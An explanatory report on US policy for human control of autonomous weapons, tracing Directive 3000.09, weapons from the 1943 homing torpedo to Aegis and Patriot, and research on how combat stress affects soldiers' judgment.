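# Human control of weapons in US defence policy: the historical claim, the limits of soldiers under stress, and the revision for AI

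## What does "human control" of a weapon mean in US policy?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs how the US military develops and uses weapons able to find and strike targets with little or no help from a person. The department issued the directive, titled "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. After President Trump ordered an update, a department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Informally, a person is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot strike a target until that person approves.

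The phrase appears in neither version of the directive, and an article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, says the omission was intentional. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The current text doesn't use the term "human control" either. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used it once, in the definition of one class of weapon, and the 2023 revision changed it to "operator control". Both versions set requirements for design, testing, approval and use, and neither makes a claim about what operators have "always" done.

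The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The January 2023 directive contains no equivalent commitment for other weapons.

The official also told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This claim has firmer support in the directive, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. But a person can be responsible for a strike without having approved it, so assigning responsibility does not ensure that a human is in the loop.

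### From finding a target to striking it

Soldiers and engineers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. Suppose a drone is searching a road for enemy armour. Its camera picks up an object (the directive's word is "acquiring"), follows it, and identifies it as a probable tank. Software may then cue the operator, or draw their attention to it. A person or a machine chooses the tank as the target, and if there are several, they need an order of priority. The drone or its operator then times the shot, and a guidance system steers the munition through its last seconds of flight.

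Two of these steps, selecting and engaging, determine how the department classifies a weapon. Selecting means picking the particular target, and engaging means applying force to it. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, even if software does nearly everything else on the list, including identifying possible targets and deciding when to fire.

The Department of Defense has changed its definition of target selection. Its 2012 glossary defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which is a decision, while its 2023 glossary defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Since software in a semi-autonomous weapon may already identify "potential" targets, the boundary now lies between identifying something as a possible target and identifying it as the one to strike. That difference can be slight on an operator's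 screen, where a box appears around a vehicle.

### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, should engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example is the Javelin, an infantry anti-tank missile. The gunner locks its seeker onto a tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself.

An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy drone as an early weapon that arguably meets this definition. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars once its crew has decided where to send it.

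An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile and open fire while a sailor watches, ready to stop the gun.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these classes to the informal terms. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones have the human out of the loop. The match is useful as an approximation but inaccurate in several places.

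The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, because the machine still selects targets even though the operator can veto its selection. The two classes therefore overlap, although the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop suggest three separate classes.

Lock-on-after-launch homing missiles fit the map badly for a different reason. Such a missile switches on its seeker in flight and homes in on what the seeker finds in its field of view, or "acquisition basket", without anyone approving the final lock. The Department of Defense nevertheless classes it as semi-autonomous, provided that its users follow tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on. The human "in the loop" estimates before launch what will be in the basket, and that estimate can be wrong.

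Target groups make it even less clear what a person has selected. The 2023 directive added a definition of a specific target group, which includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a general class of targets or every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still striking the group that a person selected. The directive's general limits on time and area would narrow the search, but they would not identify which tanks had belonged to the formation.

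The word "intended" causes the largest mismatch between the policy's categories and actual weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only selected targets, so its class depends on how people plan to use it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the operator *in* the loop. The same aircraft could belong to either class, so outsiders cannot settle an argument over a weapon's class by inspecting the hardware. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had acted autonomously in Libya, after a 2021 United Nations report described its potential use against convoys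 and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that conclusion and says a human operator is responsible for the drone's strikes.

US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons with a human out of the loop, though many must first pass a review by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service states this to correct news reports to the contrary. It is less clear whether any such weapon has passed the review. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed these weapons. Just Security found no reports that the military had deployed offensive ones, but also no direct statement that it had not.

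### Judgment before launch, control after it

A commander can exercise a good deal of judgment in launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards, if control means the power to direct or stop a weapon while it operates. For example, a commander may want to destroy enemy air-defence radars in a valley. The commander studies recent intelligence, confirms that no friendly unit is operating a radar nearby, checks the rules of engagement and the weapon's test record, and limits where and for how long the weapon may search. The commander then launches a radar-hunting drone that has no link back to its crew. If the enemy unit surrenders ten minutes later, or an allied radar moves into the valley, the commander cannot redirect or stop the drone.

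A weapon like this could satisfy the directive's central standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The drone would also have to keep to a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it could not, it would have to break off or obtain further input from an operator, and without a data link it could only break off. These limits apply the commander's earlier judgment during the flight, but they cannot cover a surrender that nobody foresaw.

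US policy deliberately sets no fixed level of "appropriate" human judgment. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" and argued that the right level differs between weapons, domains of warfare and even functions within a single weapon. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a ship's last-ditch defences and a drone on a long search, but it means that the standard alone does not guarantee that a person will approve each target.

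The directive comes closer to requiring control for weapons that use AI. It incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, but the wording does not specify whether a person must have that ability or whether the system's own software may have it instead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the order behind the current update, goes further by requiring the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, an AI-guided drone that nobody can recall would not meet this requirement once launched.

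### Who can change the rules

These requirements come from instruments of different rank. A lower one has to be consistent with those above it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who can change it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the yearly National Defense Authorization Act | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, through another statute | Nobody, unless the statute gives an official that power |
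| Presidential memorandum, such as NSPM-11 | The president | The president or a successor | The president, or officials whom the memorandum empowers |
| Department directive, such as 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense signed both versions | The department's leadership, on its own initiative or on the president's order | The Deputy Secretary, for the senior review only, in cases of urgent military need |
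| Rules of engagement | Commanders, within limits that the president and the Secretary of Defense set | The same commanders or their superiors | No separate waiver; a superior issues a new order |

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is in the third row. Congress has so far mainly required the Department of Defense to report on its policy, without fixing what the policy must contain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense must by law notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the judgment standard into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves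 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill became law with that provision, the department could no longer change the standard on its own.

A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch, but a president can easily undo it. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced an earlier one, National Security Memorandum-25. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It uses the title "Secretary of War", after the department's secondary name since September 2025. The memorandum must operate within existing law and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

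The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objected that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no policy on autonomous weapons applied to the whole government. In urgent cases, the waiver can lift the review in which senior officials verify that a weapon allows for human judgment. It does not lift the requirement that the weapon allow for that judgment, which is in a different paragraph of the directive.

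Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against what they may use their weapons, can put a person in the loop where the directive does not. A commander may order that no weapon fire without an operator's approval, even one that the department has cleared to select its own targets. Commanders have much less freedom to reduce human control, because the directive bars them from using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without senior approval, apart from a few exempt uses such as the supervised defence of ships and bases.

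## Were American weapons ever fully human-controlled?

American weapons were never fully human-controlled, if that means a person approves every strike. The United States has used weapons that steer themselves to a target since 1943, and by the 1980s it had weapons in service that could also pick the target. An official told NOTUS that an operator "has always been in the loop", but this is wrong even if the official meant only the years since the directive appeared in 2012. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air defences were in service throughout those years, and each can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in a 2026 paper. People made important decisions about all of these weapons, but often before any particular target had appeared.

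### Weapons that nobody could call back

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, calls the Mark 24 torpedo the first mass-produced American weapon to carry out part of an attack autonomously. In May 1943 an American patrol aircraft dropped one on the German submarine U-640 and sank it, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. A US Navy report, *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, dates the weapon's first success to July 1943.

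The torpedo had four underwater microphones around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. Its body muffled sound coming from the opposite side, so a submarine to the left sounded louder in the left microphone than in the right. A circuit compared the two signals and used the rudder to steer towards the stronger one, and a second circuit steered the torpedo up or down in the same way.

The aircrew chose the submarine, and their last decision was to release the Mark 24 torpedo. The same was true of a depth charge, which nobody could recall either. But the torpedo's course after release depended on the sounds its microphones picked up, and it could not distinguish an enemy propeller from a friendly one. According to the Navy report, the war's acoustic weapons "indiscriminately attacked the source" of a sound.

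Designers and commanders put limits on the Mark 24 homing torpedo. To protect ships on the surface, a depth control overrode the homing if the torpedo rose above about 40 feet. Allied aircraft did not drop it while working with surface escorts. Even so, a homing torpedo once chased a British warship, HMS Biter. The Navy had good reason to accept the risk, because American crews sank 22 percent of the submarines they attacked with the Mark 24, compared with 9.5 percent for depth charges.

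People had a larger role in SAGE, the computer network that directed North American air defence from 1958. The computer in each centre combined radar reports into aircraft tracks and calculated guidance for fighters and missiles. Its designers left human operators to identify aircraft and commit weapons (Everett, Zraket and Bennington, *Sage*). A weapons director designated the target and handed it to an intercept director, who launched a missile or sent a fighter. SAGE could not launch anything by itself, although its designers had considered automatic launch, according to *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a lecture by Earnest, Wong and Edwards, two of the system's engineers and a historian.

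One of the missiles was the BOMARC, which could carry a nuclear warhead and served from 1960 to 1972. SAGE steered it until it was about 10 miles from its target, according to Spaceline's *Bomarc A Fact Sheet*, and then a radar in its nose took over. A person had chosen the bomber, but the missile flew those last 10 miles without control from the ground. That would take about 18 seconds at its top speed, which FAS's *Boeing CIM-10A "BOMARC"* gives as 1,975 miles an hour.

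With CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, people no longer chose the individual target. The mine was anchored in deep water and held a torpedo. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, its sonar and computer could distinguish a submarine from a surface ship by sound, and when a submarine came close, the mine released the torpedo, which attacked only submerged targets. People made their last decisions when they laid and activated the mine, which could be long before any submarine arrived.

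Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack by CAPTOR extremely low, because there was no civilian traffic at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. These reasons are a good defence of where people put the mines, but they don't show that anyone approved the shots. The Navy has since retired CAPTOR and ordered a prototype successor called Hammerhead. Hammerhead is also meant to detect and classify submarines before releasing a torpedo, as Scott reports in *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*.

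The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the Navy fielded in the early 1980s, could hit a different ship from the one its crew had chosen. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship whose distance they had estimated. If the missile's radar found nothing there, the missile searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship making 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 700 square nautical miles, which could also contain other ships. In Work's classification, the missile is an autonomous weapon. The Navy never used it in combat and later withdrew it.

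### Defences that fire unless someone stops them

The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems date from around the 1980s, and all three let a crew choose how much of an engagement to automate.

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, which ships carry as a last defence against missiles. In manual mode, it finds and tracks a threat but fires only when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it compares the speed and course of each approaching object with set criteria and fires on any that meets them. The operator's only role in this mode is to order it to hold fire.

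Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew can approve each engagement or set conditions in advance under which the system engages automatically. Those conditions may cover an object's speed, height, heading and position. An officer who activates them decides what kind of object the ship will shoot at, without knowing which objects will appear.

The Army's Patriot missile system works on the same principle. In one mode, the computer recommends targets and an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system engages targets that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. Crews can also keep the launchers on "standby", which prevents them from firing until someone switches them to "ready". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer's order to bring launchers to ready during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was enough to set off an engagement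 the officer had not intended.

Operators can quickly retake control of both Aegis and Patriot, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. But an operator who can veto a shot controls it only if there is time to notice that the shot would be wrong. Otherwise, the last effective human decision is to switch on the automatic mode.

| Weapon and approximate start of service | Who or what chose the target | Last human decision before the shot or impact | Could anyone stop it afterwards? |
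|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 torpedo, 1943 | The aircrew chose a submarine; the torpedo homed on sound | Releasing the torpedo | No |
| BOMARC missile under SAGE, 1960 | A weapons director | Launch, then guidance from the ground | The ground had no control over the last 10 miles or so |
| CAPTOR mine, 1979 | The mine, among submarines that came near it | Laying and activating the mine | Nobody supervised it |
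| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, early 1980s | The crew chose a ship; the missile attacked what its radar found | Launch | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, 1980 | The gun's computer, by set criteria | Switching on the mode, unless the operator has time to intervene | Yes, for a few seconds |
| Aegis in automatic mode, 1980s | The ship's computer, under conditions the crew activated | Activating the conditions, unless the crew has time to intervene | Yes, until it fires |
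| Patriot in automatic mode, 1980s | The battery's computer, by set criteria | Choosing the mode and readying the launchers, unless the crew has time to intervene | Yes, until it fires |

### Why crews handed over the shot

The Navy first saw that it needed faster air defence in 1945, when Japanese suicide aircraft attacked its ships in large numbers off Okinawa. Anti-ship missiles later gave crews even less time to react.

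Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 3 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides it at first. The ship's radar, 20 metres above the water, gets a line of sight to the missile when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then needs about 83 seconds to reach the ship.

A crew might take 10 seconds to confirm that the radar contact is real, 20 to identify it and 10 to get permission to fire. By then the missile would be 13 kilometres away. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second would meet it about 11 seconds later, nearly 10 kilometres from the ship, which leaves time for another shot if the first misses. So a well-trained crew has time to approve an engagement against a single missile.

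Several missiles at once are much harder for one officer to handle. If each takes 20 seconds of the officer's attention, four take 80 of the 83 seconds, and the last approval comes too late to be useful. Automatic modes exist mainly for raids like this, which would overwhelm human operators.

A short-range gun has no time to spare even against a single missile. The missile crosses its last 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds, and the gun has to destroy it far enough away that the wreckage does not hit the ship. If that distance is at least 500 metres, the gun has only 5 seconds, and its rounds need some of that time to reach the missile.

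Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that people need at least 3 seconds to grasp a situation even minimally, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. The estimate draws partly on research into drivers of automated cars. A sailor might press a button within 5 seconds, but could hardly check in that time whether the radar was right. The group wants Congress to require that a human have at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but even its proposal exempts time-critical defences.

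Other militaries also have defences that can engage automatically under human supervision, because some attacks come too fast for a person to respond. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with such defences.

The Navy automated CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk for reasons other than speed. It wanted CAPTOR to work where no crew could be present, and the Tomahawk to search for a target whose position was uncertain. In principle, a person could have approved their attacks if a reliable communications link had existed. A Phalanx operator would have only seconds to decide, even with a perfect link.

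### What people did decide

People chose where to lay the mines, when to put a gun into automatic mode and which classes of target a weapon could attack. They also remained answerable for the result.

Sometimes officials decided not to field a weapon. Work describes LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that the military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could travel up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the department's leaders judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and given an enemy something to attack.

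Work believes that a weapon can select a target and still meet the standard of human judgment, as long as a person deliberately started the sequence in order to carry out a lawful attack. He gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small munitions, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle. Under a rule that a person must approve each attack, the bomb would need 40 operators, who would have only seconds to decide. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which are less accurate and could do more harm to civilians.

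This is a persuasive argument against making a person approve every shot, but it also concedes that American forces have not done so.

The official's claim would be true if "the loop" included the decision to activate a weapon, but it would then mean very little. A soldier who buries a landmine would still be in the loop when someone stepped on it weeks later. Scharre and Horowitz use the term in its ordinary sense and count people as out of the loop once a mine is active. They also argued in 2015 that, with rare exceptions, autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. That argument affects whether the Phalanx should be called an autonomous weapon, but not who approves its shots.

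Decisions made in advance can still be careful ones. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares them to the directives in which patients record the treatment they want if they later cannot choose. Under her proposal, before deploying a fast weapon, commanders would study its behaviour in slowed-down simulations, consult experts and record what the weapon is allowed to do. But like a patient's directive, a commander's may not cover what actually happens. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for the method to work.

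### Written rules and learned behaviour

Predictability depends partly on how engineers build the software. Aegis and Patriot run on what a journalist quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "deterministic IF-THEN codes". A simplified rule might be that if an object is approaching the ship, is faster than a set speed, is below a set height and does not answer a request to identify itself, then the system engages it. For any combination of those four conditions, an engineer can work out what the system should do and check that it does. After an accident, investigators can trace which conditions the object met.

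Developers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing such a rule. To build one that recognises tanks, they feed a program thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model may contain millions of these numbers, which fully determine its behaviour. Engineers can't read them as a list of conditions, so they learn what the model will do mainly by testing it.

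Tests give weaker assurance. A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen images could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This limit applies only to images from the same kinds of places and conditions as the test set.

The Department of Defense ran into this problem with Maven, its software for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Developers first trained its image recognition on data from the wars in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans tried to use Maven in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was little use until developers added images of Ukraine to the training data. A written rule can also fail in a new place, but an engineer can read it and look for the condition that no longer fits.

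Machine learning does not in itself take a person out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to its operator as separate matters. A tripwire mine is among the simplest weapons, yet it explodes without anyone's approval, while a sophisticated trained model may only draw a box around a vehicle for a person to examine. The danger grows when a weapon combines learned behaviour with little or no supervision, because nobody has read the rule it learned or is checking the result.

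Written rules did not always make the older weapons predictable. BOMARC's test mode let crews send simulated firing commands to the missiles without launching them. An engineer reviewing the design noticed that if a crew sent these commands and then turned the switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise and fire.

The telephone lines that carried SAGE's commands to the missiles also had a fault. If the main line failed, a device switched to a backup, but if the backup had failed too, the device amplified the noise on the line into a random stream of data. Earnest and colleagues recall that an engineer calculated that such a stream would produce a firing command by chance in a little over two minutes. A launch also required a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, so a missile would probably rise into firing position and then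 abort. Earnest published a report on the fault, and by his account a missile near Washington rose and aborted in this way two weeks later.

These cases show that people can write every rule in a system and still fail to foresee how the rules will combine. They weaken the contrast with machine learning but do not remove it. Engineers found both BOMARC faults by studying the design, before either caused an accident, and both repairs were easy. For the telephone lines, they only had to make the device shut down when the backup failed. A developer who finds a fault in a trained model usually has to add new examples, retrain it and repeat the tests, in case the change has introduced errors elsewhere.

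That advantage belongs mostly to engineers, who have the drawings and the time to study them. The Patriot officer in Iraq was also working with a written rule, but during the engagement either did not know or did not remember that "ready" meant the system would fire.

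## What does combat stress do to a soldier's judgment?

Combat stress, the combined effect of danger, fatigue, sleep loss and overload, impairs many soldiers' attention and memory and slows their decisions. It can also make them fire too soon and treat civilians worse. The effects vary widely, and some people judge well in conditions that impair others' judgment. Most of the evidence comes from training courses and simulations because, as *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* explains, security and research-ethics rules prevent such research during live operations.

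### Sleep loss and exhaustion

In 2002 the psychologist Harris Lieberman and colleagues published a study of 68 trainees in "Hell Week", a very hard part of Navy SEAL training. After 72 hours of exertion with almost no sleep, the trainees' working memory and mood had worsened, and their vigilance had fallen by 37 percent. A sailor watching an automatic gun also needs vigilance, which is the ability to keep noticing rare, faint signals.

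The researchers then gave each trainee a capsule of placebo or of 100, 200 or 300 milligrams of caffeine. The *International society of sports nutrition position stand* reports that the two higher doses improved vigilance and reaction time, and *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* adds that they did not harm marksmanship. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* (Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues, 2014) found similar benefits in 20 Special Forces personnel who stayed awake for three nights and slept four hours each afternoon.

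In 2005, Lieberman's group studied 31 soldiers from an elite Army unit in simulated combat. After 53 hours with little sleep, the soldiers' reaction times had worsened by about 20 percent and their speed on a memory task by about 40 percent.

Neither study can isolate the effect of sleep loss, because the men were also hungry and physically worn out. Hope (2016), in *Effects of stress and fatigue on police officer response and recall*, describes experiments in which physical exertion made people shoot less accurately and choose to stop running and fire from further away. The trainees also knew that nobody was trying to kill them, so the studies did not test the effect of fearing death. Men who volunteer for elite units may also cope better than the average soldier.

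Much of the damage seems to be temporary. Lieberman and colleagues tested 15 soldiers within two hours of the last exercise at the Army's Ranger School, then after 48 hours of rest and after 108 days. The soldiers' scores improved over time, according to *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*. But only eight soldiers came back for the final test, and practice may explain some of the improvement.

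Soldiers in a long campaign may get no such rest. Two Army doctors, Roy Swank and Walter Marchand, described the result in *Combat Neuroses* (1946), a study of American infantry in Normandy. In their account, soldiers became more effective as they learned to recognise danger, held steady for a time, then declined into exhaustion. The National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress* puts the sharp decline at about 30 days of combat and a "near vegetative state" at 45. Schultz, in an article for the Warfare History Network, repeats a famous claim usually traced to Swank and Marchand's study, that 98 percent of the men still alive after 60 days of such fighting became psychiatric casualties.

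This figure covers men who survived two months of unusually intense fighting, so it does not describe combat in general. Doctors also made the diagnoses without modern criteria. American commanders in the same war judged that an average soldier could last about 200 days in combat before suffering serious psychiatric damage, according to *General Eisenhower warns of the risk of "shell shock"* (2009). The two estimates are too far apart for either to be used to predict when a soldier will break down. Both sources agree, however, that courage and training only delay a breakdown, and that intensity and rest affect how soon it comes.

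### What frightened people see and remember

Under threat, people tend to concentrate on whatever looks most dangerous and stop checking everything else. A soldier watching a man's hands for a weapon may miss a child behind the man or an order on the radio. This narrow focus can save the soldier's life if the man is armed, but it does harm when the soldier misses something that should have changed the decision.

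Police researchers have measured some of these effects with devices that track an officer's gaze. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 such studies, published up to 2026. Some used a cannon to fire plastic pellets at officers' legs, which more than doubled the officers' reported anxiety. In another study, shooting accuracy fell modestly, from about 85 percent to 80 percent, when officers came under return fire.

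Officers can also learn where to look. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a 2022 live-fire experiment, compared police cadets who had traditional firearms training with cadets who practised controlling their gaze and attention. The traditionally trained group got better at hitting a plain geometric target quickly, while the gaze-trained group got better at deciding whether to shoot. Skill with a weapon and judgment about when to use it are therefore at least partly separate.

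Severe stress also damages memory for faces. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, studied 509 service members at military survival schools, which teach troops to withstand capture. They spent 12 hours in a mock prison camp and went through two interrogations, a stressful one that included physical confrontation and a milder one. A day after their release, they tried to identify the interrogators. Among those who viewed a live line-up, 30 percent correctly identified the interrogator from the stressful session, compared with 62 percent for the milder one.

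Officers who felt absolutely certain were no more accurate than those who expressed some doubt, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification*. In a later study of more than 800 Navy and Marine Corps personnel at a survival school, Morgan's team could alter people's fresh memories of the experience by giving them false information. Morgan told the Yale Alumni Magazine, in *Ah yes, I remember it well*, that this took "relatively little effort".

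Hope notes in *From the lab to operational response* that many laboratory studies use much weaker stress and don't find these difficulties. Survival school is closer to war than a laboratory is, but it is still a course with a known end. Morgan's experiments also tested memory after the event, so they give good reason to doubt a soldier's confident account of who was at a checkpoint yesterday, but are weaker evidence of whether the soldier identified the person correctly at the time.

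### Firing too soon

Experiments on the decision to shoot usually show participants a series of armed and unarmed figures, or enemies and friends, and count the mistakes. The overall score can mislead when most of the figures are armed. In one drill from *Examining cognition in action* (2025), participants saw 25 images of armed attackers and 5 of unarmed people, each for one second. Someone who fired every time would score 83 percent despite shooting every unarmed person, so the researchers used accuracy on the five unarmed images as their main measure. Participants who did better on laboratory tests of attention also tended to do better on combat tasks like this one.

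Psychologists distinguish a person's ability to tell enemies from friends, called sensitivity, from the person's readiness to shoot when unsure, called bias. They calculate sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of enemies the person shoots, F is the share of friends the person shoots, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

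Suppose a soldier faces 100 enemies and 100 friends and shoots 84 of the enemies and 16 of the friends. Then z(H) is about 1, z(F) is about −1, and d′ is 2. Now suppose the soldier becomes more willing to shoot, and shoots 93 enemies and 31 friends. The two values become 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still 2. The soldier is no worse at telling the groups apart, but shoots nearly twice as many friends.

A 2024 experiment with military personnel, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, used this method and threatened participants with an electric shock in some trials. Under that threat, they responded sooner and felt less confident, but they were just as good at telling friend from foe. Unclear images did more harm, because participants who could not see the figures well leaned towards shooting and hit more friends as well as more enemies.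 The threat of a shock is milder than enemy fire, so the experiment can't show that frightened soldiers in battle would still tell friend from foe as well. It does suggest that poor information can cause wrongful shootings even among people who are fairly calm.

*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, a 2021 study of close combat, used role players, which made the test more realistic. Each of the 24 participants had training ammunition and met an armed attacker, an unarmed person behaving aggressively and an unarmed person who was passive. All 24 shot the attacker, six shot the aggressive unarmed person and two shot the passive one. One participant shot both unarmed people, so seven shot someone unarmed. That error rate would be alarming at a real checkpoint, but the other 17 participants judged correctly under the same pressure.

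Expectation can affect a whole unit in the same way. In November 1943, after a night of fighting on Makin Island in the Pacific, an American engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees. Men began firing at bushes and trees across the area. The engineer then admitted that he had seen no enemy and had only heard firing, but the men kept shooting despite shouted orders to stop. The Army's history of the battle, quoted in American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*, criticizes "trigger-happy" men.

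### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

The Army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote the manuscript behind that account of Makin, but he became famous for the opposite claim. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen fired at the enemy in a given battle of the Second World War. He attributed this to fear and an inner resistance to killing. He cited group interviews with infantry companies soon after combat as his evidence, and historians repeated his figure for decades.

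In *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), Roger Spiller, who taught history at the Army's staff college, argued that the data behind Marshall's figure had never existed. He noticed that the number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed kept changing, from about 400 in his book to 603 in lectures and "something over 500" by 1957. Marshall also said each interview took two to four days. Even at two days each, 400 interviews would have taken 800 days and continued until well after the war.

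Spiller also found no statistics in Marshall's letters or surviving field notebooks. John Westover, Marshall's assistant at most of the European interviews, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Westover defended Marshall, his old chief, in a letter that the magazine printed as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He conceded that Marshall had exaggerated the number of interviews, estimating the true number at perhaps a hundred, and had given a figure for something he could not measure. But Westover had seen many soldiers hang back in combat, and he thought Marshall's generalisation contained "the essence of truth".

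A later witness gives Marshall a little more support. Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted him in Korea in 1953, told Chambers that firing did come up in interviews, though only incidentally (*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, 2003). When Brennan asked whether the percentages were supportable, Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer about how Marshall had reached them. Chambers thinks the figure "was probably a guess".

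Even if Marshall's figure were sound, it would not prove that soldiers resist killing. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall could have met most companies only once, so he could not know whether the same men held their fire in every battle or different men did each time. Soldiers also had ordinary reasons not to shoot, such as seeing no target, having orders to wait, or not wanting to give away their position.

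The complaints in Canadian records from the same war are mostly about too much firing. British and Canadian weapons staff interviewed men from more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and apparently found no widespread failure to fire. The lack of any mention is weak evidence by itself, but the staff were studying how infantrymen used their weapons and had good reason to report such a problem. Engen also cites a large wartime survey by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, in which shooting before seeing a target was a more common error among new American replacements than freezing.

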